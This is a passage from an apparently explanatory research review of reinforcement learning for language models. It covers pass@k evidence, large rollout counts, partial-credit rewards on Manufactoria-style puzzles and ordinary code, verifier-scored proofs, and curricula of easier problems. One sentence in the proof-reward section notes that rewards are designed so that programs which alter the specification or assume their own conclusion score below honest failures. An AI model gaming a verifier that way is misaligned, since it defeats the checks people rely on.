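Longer training can't explain all of the gains in *Scaling Up RL*. The team used dynamic sampling, which dropped a mathematics problem from the batch if all its rollouts failed, so more steps on that problem added nothing directly. Programming rewards, however, were the share of test cases passed, and the puzzle checkers also gave graded scores, so an incomplete solution could earn some reward. Over the eight runs, the team also added data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the length limit, and raised the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 for a time. No experiment in the paper varies duration, or the range of tasks, while holding the rest fixed.

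The puzzle figure also reflects a change in answer format. The base model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it kept putting its answers in a box when the checker required them between tags. On several harder categories, including games and abstract pattern puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the team attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

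*Scaling Up RL* reports average scores and no pass@k at large k, so it can't show whether the set of solvable problems grew. Wu and colleagues ran that comparison on a version of the model that NVIDIA had released. They corrected for answer format first. Four of the puzzle types show how varied the outcomes were:

| Puzzle | Base, k = 1 | Trained, k = 1 | Largest k tested | Base, largest k | Trained, largest k |
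|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-node graph | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Planning box moves | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |

The base model solves all of the dice puzzles when given 8,192 rollouts but none when given four, so sampling only four makes the trained model's success look like a newly learned skill. The evidence from graph colouring is nearly as clear. The trained model usually succeeds on its first attempt, while the base model needs thousands of attempts to reach similar coverage. In both cases RL made very rare successes common, which is a large practical gain even if the model learned no new skill.

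The box-moving puzzles are the best candidate for a case where training enlarged the set of problems the model can solve. The trained model solved 34.3% of them with 512 attempts, about as many as the base model solved with 16,384, and it still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could already do the individual steps but rarely got them all right in one attempt, or rarely wrote the plan in an acceptable form. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these hypotheses.

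Outside the puzzles, the trained model solved fewer questions overall than the base model. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, it solved 36 that the base model had missed and missed 163 that the base model had solved. Each model had 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in the other subjects. The base model may be able to solve some of the 36 as well, because even 8,192 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as one in 2,700 at the 95% confidence level.

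### Hundreds of rollouts per problem

A later version of NVIDIA's model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cause was too few rollouts per problem, and raises the number from 16 to 512.

Their argument starts from a simplified model of one update, in which the language model chooses a single token and some tokens are correct. Let Q be the total probability of the correct tokens. With N samples and learning rate η, the update changes Q by

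ΔQ = (η/N) × [(R_c − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R_w)QB + S(QU_w − (1 − Q)U_c)].

R_c and R_w are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens, and S is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities for the sampled correct and wrong tokens, respectively. U_c and U_w are the same sums for the unsampled correct and wrong tokens.

The first term is the gain from rewarding correct samples, and the second is the gain from penalizing wrong ones. Neither can be negative. The third term comes from everything the run did not sample, and it can be positive or negative. For example, when the sampled rewards are positive on balance, raising the probability of the sampled tokens lowers the probability of the others, including correct ones that the batch missed.

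Drawing more samples leaves fewer tokens unsampled. On average, a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to the sum of squared probabilities over unsampled tokens, where N is the number of samples. If p is 1%, the chance that the token never appears is 85% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, very large samples eliminated these accidental losses.

The protection doesn't extend to extremely rare solutions. If p is one in a million, 512 draws miss the token 99.95% of the time. When no sample is correct, A is zero and each remaining term is at most proportional to Q. A model that puts almost no probability on correct answers therefore gains almost nothing. The simulation doesn't test this case, because 10,000 of its 128,000 tokens were correct.

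In the real experiment, Liu and colleagues continued training the stalled 1.5-billion-parameter model with either 16 or 512 rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 and the Reasoning Gym score from 61.29 to 61.45 after 134 hours. With 512 rollouts, the scores reached 62.85 and 62.82 after 123 hours, and both were still rising at 174 hours. The share of samples that survived dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%, and the hardware generated samples about twice as fast.

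At equal compute, the model trained with 512 rollouts had an average success rate 0.33 percentage points higher across more than 10,000 test problems, a reliable but small difference. On a few benchmarks neither method brought consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suspect that even 512 rollouts were too few for the harder problems. Since they report accuracy on single attempts, the result shows that a stalled run can start improving again, but not that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

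### Early discovery in a very large model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter model directly after pre-training, without human-written solutions. The model learned from fewer samples than a 104-billion-parameter model and reached higher peak performance.

On one account, training has two phases. In the first, called discovery, the range of problems the model can solve expands. In the second and much longer phase, called sharpening, the model becomes more reliable within that range. If this is right, the two sides of the dispute may partly be describing different stages of training.

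It is harder to say what the model discovers early on. A model fresh from pre-training seldom writes out a long derivation, so Tang and colleagues designed the first stage to amplify the unlikely tokens that begin one. They also encouraged longer answers and gradually raised the length limit. A model that learns to work through problems at length will solve more of them, including some that it would almost never have solved with shorter answers. Tang and colleagues describe the process as unlocking dormant pathways, which sounds more like large-scale elicitation than the creation of new procedures. NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to write long solutions by imitating R1, so it had less of this left to discover during RL.

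### Rare successes and absent ones

More compute is a workable answer for a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed to find a success, but they give a steadier update that does less accidental damage to other solutions. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, even groups of 512 would need about 2,000 visits to the same problem, on average, to produce one success.

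A problem with no successes can become solvable only through what the model learns from other problems, which is the best argument for a broad mix of tasks. But practice on one problem can also hurt performance on another through interference, and NVIDIA's model barely improved on the hardest puzzle categories despite long and varied training. The team suggested using more supervised examples to get the model started on those categories. Yue and colleagues' results also support this approach. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from R1's worked solutions, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tried.

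## Can partial credit lead a model to a task it never solves?

A programming problem usually comes with a set of tests, and a program can pass some but not all of them. If the reward is the share of tests passed, failed rollouts in the same group can earn different rewards, which GRPO can then compare. NVIDIA used this kind of partial credit for programming problems in its long runs, but combined it with many other changes. Sun and colleagues studied it more directly with DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems on which they could change the reward without changing the training algorithm.

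Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies small differences in score. If 15 rollouts pass 10 of 20 tests and one passes 11, the better program gets an advantage of about 3.87, the same as a single correct program would get among 15 failures. So partial credit can change a model quickly on problems it never solves, but the change only helps if programs that pass more tests are closer to a full solution.

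### A programming language for sorting robots

Sun and colleagues based a programming language on the robot-sorting game Manufactoria. Each program describes a factory that accepts robots with the right coloured tapes and rejects the rest. Apart from its start and end, the factory has only two kinds of node. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. In a blog post about the work, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare this to a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can read only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right.

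The benchmark has 14 families of these puzzles. In the family called HAS, the program must accept any tape that contains a given run of colours. For example, this program accepts red-and-blue tapes that contain a blue followed by three reds (BRRR):

```
START start:
    NEXT matched0

PULLER_RB matched0:
    [B] matched1
    [R] matched0

PULLER_RB matched1:
    [R] matched2
    [B] matched1

PULLER_RB matched2:
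    [R] matched3
    [B] matched1

PULLER_RB matched3:
    [R] end
    [B] matched1

END end
```

The language has no variables, so the program tracks its progress by the node the robot has reached. When the robot is at matched2, the program has just read a blue and then a red from its tape. If the next colour is blue, the robot goes back to matched1, because that blue may start a new match. If the tape runs out, no listed branch applies and the program rejects the robot.

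Besides the new syntax, Sun and colleagues give three reasons why these puzzles can't have appeared in pre-training. Players' solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites, the puzzles themselves are new, and, they argue, the solutions require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. The third reason is the weakest for HAS, because the program above matches a pattern with a finite-state machine, which is a textbook technique. The prompt explains the whole language and includes a small example, so the model doesn't have to guess the rules.

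One failed attempt by the base model was already close to a solution. Asked for a program that finds BRRR, the model proposed a finite-state machine with the right sequence of states. But its program rejected the robot at the first colour that didn't fit, so it would reject RBRRR and BBRRR, even though the model's explanation listed BBRRR as accepted. As printed, the program also leaves out the keyword that declares each node a puller.

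### From no successes to nearly all

The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each, though this does not rule out a very small success rate. The HAS family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Sun and colleagues trained the model using GRPO with no KL penalty, sampling 768 rollouts per step, 16 on each of 48 problems.

With an outcome reward from the start, the model learned nothing, as expected when every attempt in a group fails. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps, but then its score levelled off with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

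After this warm-up, Sun and colleagues switched the model to the outcome reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and the finished model solved essentially all of the test problems. Those problems require patterns that weren't in the training set, so the model must have learned a method that works across the family.

Even a tiny success rate is useful at this scale. With 768 rollouts per step, a model with a 0.01% success rate produces a correct program about once every 13 steps, and at 1% it produces about eight per step. The warm-up therefore only had to make correct programs appear occasionally, and training on the outcome reward could then raise the success rate further.

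One likely reason the model needed the switch is that partial credit also rewards programs that are nearly right. Suppose that eight rollouts in a group pass 50% of the tests, seven pass 90% and one passes them all. With partial credit, the correct program gets an advantage of about 1.42, and each of the seven near misses gets about 0.93. Together, the near misses have more than four times the weight of the correct program, so the update mostly makes near misses more likely. With an outcome reward, only the correct program has a positive advantage.

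Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and sudden rise when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, on HAS. They also saw both with the 4-billion-parameter model on REGEX, a puzzle family about matching more general patterns, although performance there collapsed when training continued too long. The base model could already solve REGEX problems occasionally, and after a 100-step warm-up it trained faster and more steadily than it did with the outcome reward throughout.

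The published settings list a single random seed, and 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors. The figure of 450 steps could easily be different in another run, though the general pattern has some support from other models and puzzles.

### What "grokking" means here

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term that researchers first used for something different in supervised learning. There, a network learns its training examples early on, but its accuracy on new examples stays low until much later. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) both describe grokking this way.

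In the HAS experiment, the model was failing its training problems during the plateau, so it had no memorised solutions to generalise from. The sudden rise was in its success on the training set. Grokking looks similar on a graph, with a long flat stretch followed by a jump, but its flat stretch is in test accuracy rather than training reward.

Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. It could also come from gradual improvement that the outcome reward doesn't measure. Suppose a program requires 20 independent decisions, all of which must be right. If the model gets each one right 80% of the time, about 1.2% of its programs work. At 90%, about 12% work, and at 99%, about 82%. Steady improvement in the individual decisions would therefore look like a long plateau followed by a breakthrough.

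*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It analyses a simplified transformer that can already carry out single steps but has to learn which instruction to apply at each step of a longer problem. The model trains on short and long problems together and is rewarded only for the final answer. If the long problems are much longer than the short ones, the model gets almost no reward on them for a long time, and most of that comes from lucky guesses. But training on the short problems keeps sharpening its attention to the right instruction, even after it has solved them. By the time success on the long problems reaches 1%, most of this learning has already happened, and success soon reaches 99%.

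HAS problems vary in length too (the published examples require runs of three to five colours), so something similar may have happened there. But the theory doesn't cover a warm-up with partial credit, and its transformer is far simpler than a 4-billion-parameter language model.

### Replaying successes and showing failed tests

Since correct programs were so rare during the plateau, Sun and colleagues stored every successful rollout. When the same problem came up again, they added as many as three of its most recent successes to the new group. This gives the group a positive example even if all the fresh rollouts fail. Stored rollouts can't help before the first success, so they don't replace the warm-up.

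Replay made the sudden rise happen earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level than it did with ordinary GRPO. Sun and colleagues think learning from the stored rollouts becomes less efficient as the model changes, because an earlier version generated them and they become less typical of what the current model would generate.

They then combined replay with feedback. When the model finished an answer, they replaced its end-of-text marker with a report of the tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. One round of feedback brought the rise forward again, but it also made training less stable, probably because the model hadn't written the inserted text. The model often kept its incorrect program despite the report.

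### The puzzle family that stayed at zero

The same warm-up failed on PREPEND, another Manufactoria family, in which the program has to put a given sequence, such as BR, at the beginning of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off. No program passed every test at any point in training, so switching to an outcome reward would have given the model nothing to learn from.

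Sun and colleagues sorted the families into four levels of difficulty by the average performance of four popular models in 2025. They put HAS in the second level and PREPEND in the harder third level, where only GPT-5 had more than trivial success. They conclude that whether a warm-up works depends on the model's capacity and the family's difficulty.

The rules of the language suggest a more specific explanation. A painter can write only at the end of the tape, so a program can't put BR at the front directly. One solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by BR, and then move colours from the front of the tape to the back until the marker reaches the front. For the tape RRB, this first gives RRBYBR, then YBRRRB, and finally BRRRB once the program removes the marker. The program needs the marker to detect when to stop, and if it doesn't move the colours, BR stays at the wrong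 end. A program with only some of these parts will leave the wrong tape in nearly every test. For instance, one that just adds BR to the end is right only for an empty tape and a few special cases such as BRBR.

The base model's attempt at BRRR was much easier to improve in stages. Apart from the missing keywords, it had four wrong branches, each of which rejected a robot that should have continued. Correcting any of them lets the program accept more of the right tapes without making it accept any wrong ones. Partial credit could therefore reward each correction separately, whereas PREPEND offers few such steps.

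HAS and PREPEND share a language, a base model and a training method, so the success on HAS can't show that partial credit makes unsolved problems learnable in general. Sun and colleagues also solved HAS another way, by first training the model on a related puzzle family.

### How far the learning carries

Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, called BouncingSim, to test whether a model can apply what it learns to different problems. Each problem describes a scene in which polygons bounce inside larger polygons, and the model must write a Python function that calculates their positions at any given time. Programs that simulate bouncing balls are a popular informal test of language models, so this task was not new in the way that Manufactoria was.

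The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so Sun and colleagues skipped the partial credit and used an outcome reward from the start. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems from six families, which covered rotating objects, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, multiple containers and multiple objects. Success on the training problems stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped to about 70% at around step 200. The trained model had these success rates on new problems:

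| Test problems | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths | near 0% |

Harder problems have smaller containers, faster objects and polygons with more sides, which leads to more collisions. The decline from basic to hard problems suggests that the trained model's programs handle simple scenes well but become unreliable when there is more to calculate.

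The results on combinations are more impressive because the base model scored close to zero on them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are relatively easy to combine. A model that can write code for a moving container and code for gravity can put both in one function without inventing a new method.

Sun and colleagues created the repeating paths by choosing starting conditions that make an object bounce back and forth along the same route. They interpret the model's failure on these paths as an inability to find a qualitatively new kind of solution. But a fully general simulator would, in principle, handle many of them too, so the model may have learned to write programs that suit typical scenes rather than accurate simulators.

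### Partial credit on ordinary programming problems

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested partial credit on 3,521 ordinary programming problems from two public collections, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench. They tried three base models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and ran each for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. One experiment used a schedule like that of Sun and colleagues, with partial credit for the first 256 steps and an outcome reward for the rest. These are the average results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with GRPO, on the two sets of test problems:

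| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests passed, with harder tests counting more | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Share of tests passed, then outcome reward | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up the early part of this run, but training with the outcome reward soon caught up. Partial credit also gave no reliable benefit with the other two base models or with a second RL algorithm.

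An average could hide a gain on the hardest problems, since the models could solve most of the collection. Li and colleagues also checked which training problems each finished model could solve at least once. The model trained with partial credit and the one trained with an outcome reward solved the same 2,650 problems and failed the same 774. Only 97 problems were solved by one model and not the other, split almost evenly between the two. So on ordinary problems, partial credit didn't lead the model to solve many that the outcome reward had left unsolved.

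To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which an early version of the model had produced a group of programs with none correct, and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small update based on the partial credit of the failed programs. On the whole, this barely changed the probability of the correct program. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the same kind of update made the original correct program clearly more likely.

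Within a group, some failed programs moved the model towards the correct program and others moved it away, and these effects largely cancelled out. One problem required replacing every cell of a grid with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that relied on dividing enormous numbers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a more promising method but had a logical error, so it passed fewer tests and got a lower advantage. The update therefore favoured the brute-force approach, which can never pass the remaining tests.

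Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into near misses, which needed only small repairs, and dead ends, such as programs that used the wrong algorithm or ran too slowly. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of failure in the same group. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one.

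These figures depend on an AI model's judgement of which programs were easy to repair. The update experiment tracked only one correct program per problem over a single step, so it could miss progress towards a different solution or progress that builds up slowly. Still, its findings are consistent with the training results, which didn't depend on either method.

Counting passed tests ignores that some are more informative than others. *Beyond Binary* (2026) notes that tests differ in difficulty and proposes giving them different weights. Weighting makes sense if a program can pass many easy tests without the right algorithm, but the weighted reward that Li and colleagues tried didn't beat the outcome reward either.

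### Partial credit for proofs and for steps of reasoning

Partial credit has worked better where it measures something closer to correctness. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs along with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. Software called a verifier splits the specification into proof obligations, such as showing that the output is always right or that the program never reads past the end of a list. Each obligation covers every possible input, so a program that works only on the inputs in a test can't satisfy it.

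Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into categories. If category c has N_c obligations and the verifier reports e_c failures, its score is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

and the partial credit is the weighted average of these scores. When the model writes both the code and the proof, obligations about the final result have a weight of 1 and those about safe operation have a weight of 0.5. If a task has two obligations of the first kind and four of the second, and one of each fails, the partial credit is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5, or about 0.58.

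The number of obligations is fixed before the model begins, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones. A complete and honest proof earns a bonus of 2, while a partial proof earns at most 1. This gap reduces the risk that the model will settle for partial proofs. Programs that change the specification, or assume what they should prove, score below honest failures.

After training with this partial-credit reward, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B verified 93.5% of new problems on DafnyBench, up from 66.1%. DafnyBench is a collection of programs in a language designed for verification. With an outcome reward and otherwise matching training, the model reached 71.0%. When it only had to add a proof to a correct program, the two rewards gave similar results, 76.7% and 75.2%. On SWE-Proof, a harder set based on changes to real Python projects, training with partial credit raised success at adding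 proofs from 3.1% to 68.8%.

These models started with some successes, so the results show that well-designed partial credit can speed up learning, but not whether it works on a task with a zero pass rate. Ma and colleagues believe partial credit helps because it can still rank the attempts when a whole group fails.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried partial credit on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. A second language model checked each solution for five intermediate steps and gave increasing credit for each one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% with an outcome reward and to 92.2% with partial credit.

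Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that partial credit can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. But at a 3.9% success rate, nearly half of groups of 16 would contain a correct answer, so success wasn't especially rare. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it's unclear whether what it learned would help on other problems.

In another experiment, closer to the case of a task the model never solves, Clay and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer until it gave that answer in none of 128 attempts. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, so it was completing many of the intermediate steps, but it still never reached the answer. The earlier training against that answer may have made the last step unusually hard.

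## When do easier problems open up a harder one?

Partial credit requires a way to grade unfinished solutions, which many tasks lack. Developers can instead keep the reward the same and change the problems. If a model sometimes solves an easier version of a task, ordinary RL can train it on that version, and what it learns may lead to its first successes on the hard version. RL researchers call a set of problems chosen or ordered for this purpose a curriculum.

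The evidence on curricula looks contradictory. Training on small graphs enabled a model to solve large ones it had never solved, but only some small graphs worked. In mathematics, a model trained on both easy and hard problems did worse on the hard ones than a model trained on the hard ones alone.

### Which small graphs teach the large one

After four algorithms failed on star graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, Prakash and Buvanesh retried the simplest, Dr. GRPO, changing only the training data. They replaced half of the problems with smaller graphs that had five branches of five nodes (Degree-5-Path-5). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct then learned to solve about 85% of the large graphs.

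Two other kinds of small graph didn't help. When either kind made up half of the data, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the small graphs and almost none of the large ones.

The model's written reasoning shows what it had learned from each type of graph. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, it explored two branches and then answered, which always works when there are only two. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly in the list of connections. It therefore got no practice in following a branch and going back when the branch was wrong.

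In the first failure, the model probably made mistakes on the longer branches as well as exploring too few branches. Too little exploration can't be the whole reason, because a model that traced two of the ten branches correctly would reach the target in one large graph out of five. With five rollouts per problem, about two-thirds of the groups would then contain a success for the algorithm to reinforce. The five-branch graphs may be better practice for a long search than the two-branch graphs. Their branches are the same length, but the model has to trace several of them in a row without a mistake.

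One prover from the earlier experiment had trained only on Degree-5-Path-5 and already solved about 65% of the large graphs. At that rate, more than 99% of groups contain a success, so RL on the large graphs can proceed as usual. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learns reusable moves from the small graphs, such as following a branch to its tip and returning to the centre. It then has to find the right series of moves rather than tokens, which is a much smaller search.

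It is often hard to know in advance which easy problems will teach the right skills, so Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three small graph sizes with the large one in equal parts. The model learned to solve all four. The shortcuts didn't prevent this, perhaps because a full search of the branches also earns full reward on the small graphs.

### Two puzzle families of similar difficulty

The Manufactoria puzzles allow a closer comparison between two sets of easier problems of about equal difficulty. The target was again HAS, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had never solved in 128 attempts. Instead of giving partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained the model in three stages, first on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS.

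In one intermediate family, REGEX, the model writes programs that recognise patterns such as one or more copies of BRB followed by any number of RRs. In the other, COMPR, the programs read the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and check whether it is at least a given value, such as 27. The model came close to mastering HAS after training on REGEX, but its success rate on HAS levelled off at a low value after training on COMPR.

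Sun and colleagues' explanation is that REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns in a tape, whereas COMPR involves interpreting numbers. But a finite-state machine can solve all three, so the relevant difference may be narrower. If the first colour is the leading digit, a COMPR program can keep track of the number so far, which never goes down as it reads more digits, so the program never has to return to an earlier node. A HAS program has to return to one when a partial match fails, and a REGEX program loops back when part of a pattern repeats. The base model got these backward connections wrong in its near miss at BRRR, so REGEX may have given it practice with them.

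The difficulty ratings in this comparison come from other models' scores, so COMPR could still have been harder for this model. Sun and colleagues also warn that a suitably related family won't always exist, and then partial credit may be the more practical way to start.

### Easy mathematics that holds back hard mathematics

Qu and colleagues got much less encouraging results with the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. They trained the model on 256 of these hard problems, either alone or mixed with easy ones that it solved about 30% of the time. They then measured its success on the same hard problems and on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training:

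| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% |

The easy problems made the model better at competition mathematics in general but slowed its progress on the hard problems. In the last row, pass@16 is still more than three times the base model's, but pass@1 is low. After training, the model could solve many of the hard problems occasionally, but not reliably.

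Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier research for RL's tendency to keep improving tasks that already earn reward at the expense of tasks that don't. This happens partly because the updates are imbalanced. For a problem with a 30% success rate, about 94% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. At 0.57%, the average for the hard problems, fewer than 5% do. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the easy ones supply roughly 20 times as many useful groups at the start.

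Because the problems share one set of weights, the frequent updates from easy problems can also make rare solutions to the hard problems even rarer, as in Nguyen and colleagues' account of interference. The model improves on the easy problems first and on the hard ones late, if at all.

To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained the model on just two problems at a time, one hard and one easy. They picked one easy problem very similar to the hard one and another as different from it as possible. They measured similarity by comparing the problems' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The base model solved both easy problems about equally often.

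In every run, the model soon mastered the easy problem. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model then made little progress on the hard problem and took far longer to solve it than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The result for the related problem is less clear. In their main text, Qu and colleagues describe training as slightly faster than on the hard problem alone, but in a figure caption they describe it as much slower. Either way, the related problem did less harm than the unrelated one, and it didn't produce a breakthrough like the one on star graphs.

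Interference may not explain the whole table, either. Only about a fifth of the problems in the largest mixture were hard, so if all the runs had the same number of steps, the model practiced each hard problem much less often in that run. But Qu and colleagues also found that a run with an equal mixture did better on the hard problems than the hard-only run early in training, then levelled off below it. That looks more like interference than too little practice.

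### Does a shared procedure explain the difference?

An easy problem may help if solving it exercises the procedure that the hard problem needs, which would reconcile these results. This fits the star graphs, where a single search procedure solves every large graph and the model is rewarded for learning it on the five-branch graphs. The 256 hard mathematics problems have no such common procedure. Many of them probably need different ideas, so an easy problem that helps with one may not help with the rest. Similar embeddings are also weak evidence that two problems need the same method, which may be why the related problem helped so little in the two-problem experiment.

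The order of training could also matter. Sun and colleagues stopped training on REGEX before starting on HAS, so the easier puzzles could no longer interfere with learning the harder ones, whereas Qu and colleagues kept the easy problems in throughout. But Prakash and Buvanesh also kept their small graphs in throughout, and the model still learned the large ones, so mixing easy and hard problems doesn't always cause harmful interference.

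*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) provides a more direct test by varying how closely programming problems are related while keeping the same mix of difficulties. A teacher model wrote linked chains of easy, medium and hard problems, and Qwen3-8B Base trained on either these chains or unconnected problems. The chains made the model better at medium and hard problems, but the overall differences were marginal, and the benefit depended on how training was scheduled. Relatedness seems to help on ordinary programming problems too, though far less than in the artificial tasks.

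The hardest problems in a training set often stay unsolved without easier problems chosen to lead up to them. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracked 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts, and most of them remained unsolved throughout ordinary GRPO training.

When a math problem has a short answer, a model's first success may be a guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time. Problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts had unpredictable effects. Some improved its scores on other problems, while others made it worse than before training. In one geometry problem, the rewarded rollout gave the answer, 40, with no reasoning. A long path through a graph is much harder to guess, so a reward there is better evidence that the model followed the right procedure.

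Another weakness of the shared-procedure explanation is that, in both artificial tasks, researchers identified the shared procedure after they knew which curriculum had worked. An explanation found this way can fit almost any result. A fairer test would train the model on the easy problems alone and measure its success rate on the hard ones before starting the mixed run. On the star graphs that rate is 65%, so we would clearly expect mixing to work. On hard mathematics, training on the easy problems might at first raise the rate only from one in a million to one in 10,000, which would take a great many rollouts to detect.

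### How large the steps can be

Even when easy and hard problems share a procedure, the gap between them can be too large for solving the easy ones to help with the hard ones. The theory from Huang and colleagues that may explain the sudden rise on HAS also shows why. Each problem in the theory gives a starting state and L instructions to apply in order, and the problems differ only in L.

Let Δ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next state, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Leaving aside lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues show that

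success rate ≈ Δ^L

learning signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The first factor in the learning signal makes it tiny while the model is unlikely to get through the whole problem. The second makes it fade as the individual steps become nearly perfect. For problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the formula gives these values:

| Δ | Signal from 5 steps | Signal from 15 steps | Signal from 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
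| 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.000009 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

(The table uses the same Δ for every length. In the theory, Δ is lower for longer problems, because the model has more instructions to choose from at each step.)

At first, nearly all of the signal comes from the 5-step problems. As training on them raises Δ, the 15-step problems begin to contribute, and then the 45-step problems, before the shorter ones stop contributing. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. If the data instead contains only problems of 5 and 500 steps, the signal from the long problems is still below 0.0001 when Δ reaches 0.99, while the signal from the short ones has fallen to a seventh of its value at Δ = 0.8. Progress becomes very slow, which produces the long plateau before the sudden rise.

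The theorems quantify this difference in terms of R, the ratio between one length and the next; d, the number of possible states; and C, the length of the shortest problems. When R is very large, the plateau between two levels lasts for a time proportional to d^(C − 1), up to logarithmic factors. When R is moderate, the exponent is at most CR/(C + R) − 1. With C = 10, for example, the plateau lasts on the order of d^9 when R is very large, but at most about d^0.67 when R = 2.

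These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The model is a one-layer transformer, and the part that carries out single instructions is almost perfect from the start and doesn't change during training.
- The instructions come from a mathematical structure (a non-abelian simple group) in which applying them in the wrong order almost never leads to the right final state, so shortcuts are rare.
- Training follows the exact average gradient. A real run estimates this from a few rollouts, and the estimate is zero when all of them fail.
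- Short and long problems use the same skill.

Because of the last assumption, the theory can't explain why REGEX helped and COMPR didn't. It describes how the size of the gap matters once the easier problems are of the right kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems differ in more than length, and that a hard problem may require individual steps the model hasn't learned.

They also tested the prediction on ordinary language models, using GRPO to teach multiplication of two numbers of equal length. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When it trained on every length from three to nine digits, it learned them roughly in order and achieved a noticeable success rate even on nine-digit problems. When it trained only on lengths of three, six and nine digits, its accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at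 zero.

The nine-digit problems made up a third of the data in the run that failed and only a seventh in the run that worked, so a lack of direct practice can't explain the failure. For the longest problems, though, these experiments show the plateau but not the sudden rise that should follow, which a longer run might have reached.

### Curricula that models write themselves

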